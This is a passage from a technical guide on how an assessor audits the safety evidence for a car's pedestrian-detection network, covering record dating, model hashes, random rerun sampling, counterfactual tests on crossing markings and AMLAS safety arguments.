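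The acceptance limit of 2 points has been part of XR-7 since the safety manager signed the specification on 2 March. The test plan, which the team approved on 16 March, repeats the limit and adds rules for discarding faulty image pairs. The assessor needs the version histories of both documents to confirm that the limit and the rules were set before the first result. The test lead should be able to say who chose the limit and what they knew about the results at the time.

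To check the experiment itself, the assessor opens the test log of 30 March. Version 4.2 detected 960 of 1,000 people with markings and 890 of the same 1,000 without. The assessor can recount these totals from the raw output for every pair. The assessor also asks the test engineer which pairs they discarded and when, because discarding pairs after seeing the outputs can hide a failure.

Finding report F-12, dated 3 April, records that removing the markings cut the detection rate by 7 points and that the average markings share was 31%. A useful finding gives the size of the effect, the conditions and the hazard it relates to. The assessor asks the report's author, "What else could have caused the drop?" A good answer would mention that the editing itself might have disturbed the network and point to a control test.

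The minutes of the design review on 10 April record the decision to collect 6,000 pictures of people crossing away from markings and retrain the network. The assessor also looks for a new dataset version that contains those pictures, and asks the project manager, "What result would have made you delay the release?"

In the retest report of 15 June, version 4.3 detected 962 of 1,000 people with markings and 955 without. The difference of 0.7 points has an interval from −0.2 to 1.6, so the network passes. The result counts as evidence only if the images are new, because a network can learn to handle the particular pictures it failed on. The assessor therefore asks the test lead, "How do you know that no developer had seen these images?"

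Finally, the monitoring plan requires the company to collect camera images from moments when the radar tracked a person but the network detected nobody. Each month, staff label 500 of these images and compare misses on and off crossings. The evidence is the October and November reports and a stated threshold for opening an investigation. The assessor asks the monitoring engineer, "When did this last raise an alarm, and what did you do?" If it has never raised one, somebody should feed it a known failure to check that the alarm works.

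### Four ordinary faults

The records for XR-7 are unusually tidy. A more typical file might contain any of four faults, none of which requires dishonesty.

Explanations produced after a release can't have influenced it. If the maps for version 4.3 are dated 21 September, a week after the release, the team may well have produced them for the assessor's visit. Copying a folder can change the file dates, so the assessor should compare them with the log of the computer that made the maps. Maps made after the release are acceptable if their purpose is monitoring.

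A model version that doesn't match is harder to notice, because every record may carry the right label. The assessor computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the released network and compares it with the hash in each record. If a record is labelled 4.3 but has the hash of 4.2, its map describes 4.2, the version that failed. The same fault arises if the maps come from the full network while the car runs a compressed one. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which includes rules for reviewing models built by AI agents, tells reviewers to verify that code, configuration, training history and results all refer to the same fitted model. Under those rules, correcting a working file after a model has been scored does not repair that model.

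The assessor finds missing settings when trying to rerun a map, which depends on the patch size, the texture that covers each patch and the random seed. If a record omits the patch size, the assessor could try 8, 16 and 32 pixels until one matched, but a match found that way is weak evidence. The record should count as a failure to reproduce, because dropping it from the sample would reward the team for keeping poor records.

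Software can find blank fields in a compliance record. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes machine-checkable rules for these records and tests them on constructed cases, including one with no explanation and one with no reference to the model. A check for blank fields would still pass a record that names the wrong model.

If nobody acted on finding F-12, it would still be open on 14 September, with no owner, decision or retest. Sometimes the record contains only the word "accepted" and a date. Accepting a risk can be legitimate if somebody with the authority gives reasons. The assessor can check for action by comparing the training data and settings used before and after the finding. If they are the same, the finding probably changed nothing.

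### Rerunning 59 of 400 explanations

The company has 400 explanation records for version 4.3, each with a map for one pedestrian on a crossing. It gives the assessor the full list of records with a hash of each file. The assessor then draws 59 records at random and reruns them. The company hands over the hashes before the draw so that nobody can alter the selected records before the rerun.

Suppose 20 of the 400 would fail to reproduce. The chance that the first record drawn is sound is 380/400. If it is, the chance for the next is 379/399, and so on for 59 draws:

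```
chance of missing all 20 = 380/400 × 379/399 × … × 322/342 ≈ 0.038
chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − 0.038 = 0.962
```

The assessor therefore has about a 96% chance of catching at least one faulty record. A sample of 59 is the smallest that gives 95% confidence when 5% of a very large file is faulty, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A sample of 55 would be enough for a file of 400. Financial auditors plan samples in the same way. A guide from the US housing department, HUD (2011), sets a sample of 48 for 90% confidence and a tolerable exception rate of 5%, or 23 if the tolerable rate is 10%. Both sizes assume that the sample will contain no exceptions.

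If all 59 maps reproduce, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 19 of the 400 records are faulty. A few could still be faulty, because if there were only four, the sample would have about a 47% chance of including at least one.

A random sample also provides little evidence about rare conditions. If 24 of the 400 records come from dusk, the sample will include only three or four of them on average. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, ties the necessary sample size to the objective and design of the sample. An assessor whose objective includes dusk should also rerun all 24 dusk records.

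When a record fails, the cause of the failure matters more than the failure rate. A wrong setting in a script will usually have affected every map made on the same day, so the assessor should rerun more maps from that batch.

The assessor and the company must also agree in advance how closely a rerun must match the stored map to count as reproducing it. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding, so two correctly performed runs may differ slightly. If the two sides set the tolerance only after seeing that the stored markings share is 6% and the rerun gives 8%, the company has a reason to choose one that accepts the difference, and a suspicious assessor has a reason to choose one that rejects it.

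The two sides can set the tolerance with a small trial. The team reruns 20 maps ten times each, on its own computer and the assessor's, and finds that the markings share never varies by more than 0.6 points. The two sides then agree on a tolerance of 1 point. They should also rerun the 20 maps on version 4.2. If many of the results fall within 1 point of the stored figures, the assessor can't use the markings share to distinguish the two networks, and the comparison would have to cover the whole map.

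All 59 maps reproduce. The assessor now knows that the records describe what the company's tool produced from version 4.3, but not whether the maps are faithful, because a bug that misplaced every map would misplace the reruns too.

The method can mislead even without a bug. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models that verifiably relied on false cues and tested whether three types of explanation revealed them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a way to score how well each method detects unknown cues.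 XR-7 is an easier case because it names the suspected cue, so the assessor can change the markings and see what the detector does.

### Removing and adding the markings

Object detectors often rely on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from photographs on different natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Pasted objects can look unnatural, but they found a similar pattern in unedited photographs.

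Their results are also a reason to compare detection rates directly, because average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, can stay high when a detector misses more objects. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its original average precision although its misses rose by 227%. On plain-coloured backgrounds, one detector's score improved while it detected fewer objects.

However, a company can't rely on results from somebody else's detector. In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN was less sensitive to context than YOLO, another common detector, and the effect of context varied widely by type of object. Without any background, Faster R-CNN did 61% worse on bottles but slightly better on sinks.

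For XR-7, the assessor supplies 2,000 new street images. Half show people on crossings, and an image editor removes the markings. The other half show people on plain road, and the editor adds markings. Testing both directions guards against flaws in the editing. If removal leaves a smudge that confuses the detector, the detection rate falls because of the smudge rather than the missing markings. Adding stripes won't leave the same smudge.

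Image-editing tools make mistakes that are easy to overlook. *SparseWAM* (2026), a study of driving models, used 400 image pairs for each kind of edit and had two people inspect every edited image. They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the camera view had not changed, and that the picture looked real. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of this by measuring the percentage of pixels that changed inside and outside the intended area. Large edits are a particular problem. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because its software struggled to fill bigger gaps. A crossing right in front of the car may cover more than that.

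The assessor's staff therefore inspect every pair, especially the feet, and discard bad ones before anyone runs the detector. As a control, they repaint an equal area of plain road in the crossing images, which changes the number of detections by only two.

With *n* pairs, let *b* be the number of people the network detects only with markings and *c* the number it detects only without. The difference and its 95% interval are:

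```
d = (b − c) / n
interval = d ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
```

When the assessor removes the markings, *b* is 18 and *c* is 10, so *d* is 0.8 points and the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.8.

| Images | Pairs | Detected with markings | Detected without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings removed from crossings | 1,000 | 958 | 950 | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.8) |
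| Markings added to plain road | 1,000 | 948 | 943 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| Dusk only, markings removed | 120 | 104 | 96 | 6.7 (1.6 to 11.7) |

Matching makes the test much more precise. If the images with and without markings had shown different people, rates of 958 and 950 would have given an interval from −1.0 to 2.6, and the network would have failed for lack of data.

Version 4.3 meets XR-7 in both directions, but it still seems to rely on the markings at dusk. Before the test, the assessor had decided to check dusk separately because the company's failure clusters showed a high miss rate at that time, so this pattern wasn't picked out afterwards from dozens of possible groups. With 120 pairs, the true difference could be anything from slight to serious. The assessor should record that the detector meets the requirement as written, and ask for 1,000 pairs at dusk before accepting that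 the hazard is under control.

### The same result as an AMLAS argument

A safety case has to record both what the tests established and what they left open. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces records and ends with a piece of the safety argument, a diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence.

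AMLAS accepts an interpretability requirement only if the team can link it clearly to safety. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may matter more for whether people accept a system. XR-7 therefore fits better as a robustness requirement, like their example that a component shall identify people whatever their pose. The matched images then become the main evidence, and the 400 maps show why the team ran the test.

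Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the current pattern for arguing that a model meets one requirement. Applied to XR-7, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets XR-7 | The four claims below | Whether 2 points is strict enough |
| The people who verified it worked independently of the developers | Verification log, list of who could open the images | Both groups used the same image editor |
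| It meets XR-7 on the test data | Retest report, the assessor's own test | Results at dusk |
| The test data are sufficient | Counts by light, weather and distance | Only 120 pairs at dusk, and markings from one country |
| The test computer is representative of the car's | Same outputs on both for 200 images | Still images, while the car processes video |

A small diamond in the diagram marks a claim that still needs support. The company could add a separate claim about dusk and put a diamond under it, or restrict the main claim to daylight and stop the car from relying on the detector at dusk. An assessor should reject a safety case that makes the broad claim and mentions dusk only in an appendix.

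Gauerhof's team set a good example of stating doubts. They compared their requirements with JAAD, a public set of street videos, and reported that it lacked some types of UK crossing and that most of its pedestrians were much closer than the required 50 metres. They also said they could not yet test their limit on how many video frames the detector could miss.

A company can use AMLAS to organise an argument but not to determine whether 2 points is safe, and there is still little experience of using it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied it to the simulated braking system described earlier, in what they believed was the first comprehensive use by people other than its creators. The safety case was large even though the system was so restricted, but it did not rely on explaining single outputs, so it does not test explanation records. Paterson and colleagues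 are still evaluating the method. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid in service. The second question has already come up in practice, when clinical use of a prostate cancer system revealed hazards that its designers had not identified.

### Explanation records in published work

Several recent proposals would make records like the company's a normal part of compliance. The most direct is by Goncalves and Correia (2026), in *Engineering Explainable AI Systems for GDPR-Aligned Decision Transparency*. Their system stores every decision with its input, model version, explanation and any human review, and chains the log entries together with hashes so that later tampering can be detected. It opens a review when the stability of explanations falls below a set limit. To save computing time, it can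 record basic facts about every decision and compute full explanations only for a sample. Sampling is risky when people can contest the decisions, unless the company also keeps the input and the model. Goncalves and Correia report no measurements, and their only example, a detector of unusual network traffic, is conceptual.

Other work covers parts of the problem:

- *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests whether an updated model has become worse, and stores the tolerance, confidence level and verdict so that a third party can recompute the decision. The paper does not claim that this record satisfies the AI Act.
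- *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) comes with a public folder of evidence for one model version, including commands for repeating the evaluation. The folder documents the model's performance, not explanations of its outputs.
- *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) advises buyers to ask a vendor to restore the evidence for an output from before the latest update. That is a good test, because most audits take place after a system has changed.

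*Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (2023), an older survey, sorted about 400 kinds of record from machine learning tools and studies. It grouped explanations with communication, apart from the records used for verification and oversight, which may be why explanations are a late addition to audit files.

All of this consists of designs, software and constructed cases. There is hardly any public evidence from real audits of explanation records, partly because companies usually keep their assessors' reports confidential. Nobody can say with confidence what share of a typical company's explanations would reproduce, how often findings lead to a better model, or whether assessors who check these records catch faults that others miss. The 20 faulty records in the sampling calculation are therefore an assumption about what an assessor would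 want to catch, not an estimate of what one would find.

### The assessor's table

The checks below apply to explanation work on any system described so far. An assessor with little time should start with the rerun and the product test, because their results depend least on how well the company writes.

| Activity | Record | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the requirement | Requirements specification | Trace it up to a hazard or legal duty and down to a test | No possible result would fail it |
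| Choose the method | Selection note | Ask what else the team tried on the same cases | The only reason given is popularity |
| Fix limits and tolerances | Requirements specification and test plan, with version histories | Compare the approval dates with the first test run | A limit changed after the results came in |
| Produce explanations | Explanation records | Rerun a random sample on the released model | Dates after release, wrong hash, missing settings |
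| Test the product | Inputs, edits and raw outputs | Change the suspected cue in new matched cases | A larger effect than the team reported, or one confined to certain conditions |
| Report findings | Finding reports | Recount one finding from the raw outputs | No size, conditions or owner |
| Act on findings | Design decisions | Follow each one to a new dataset, model or restriction on use | Open at release, or closed without a reason |
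| Retest | Retest report | Confirm that the cases are new and that other results have not worsened | The team reused the cases that exposed the fault |
| Monitor | Monitoring plan and reports | Feed in a known failure | No alarm |
| Archive | Old models, inputs and explanation software | Restore an explanation from before the last update | The company can produce only the picture |
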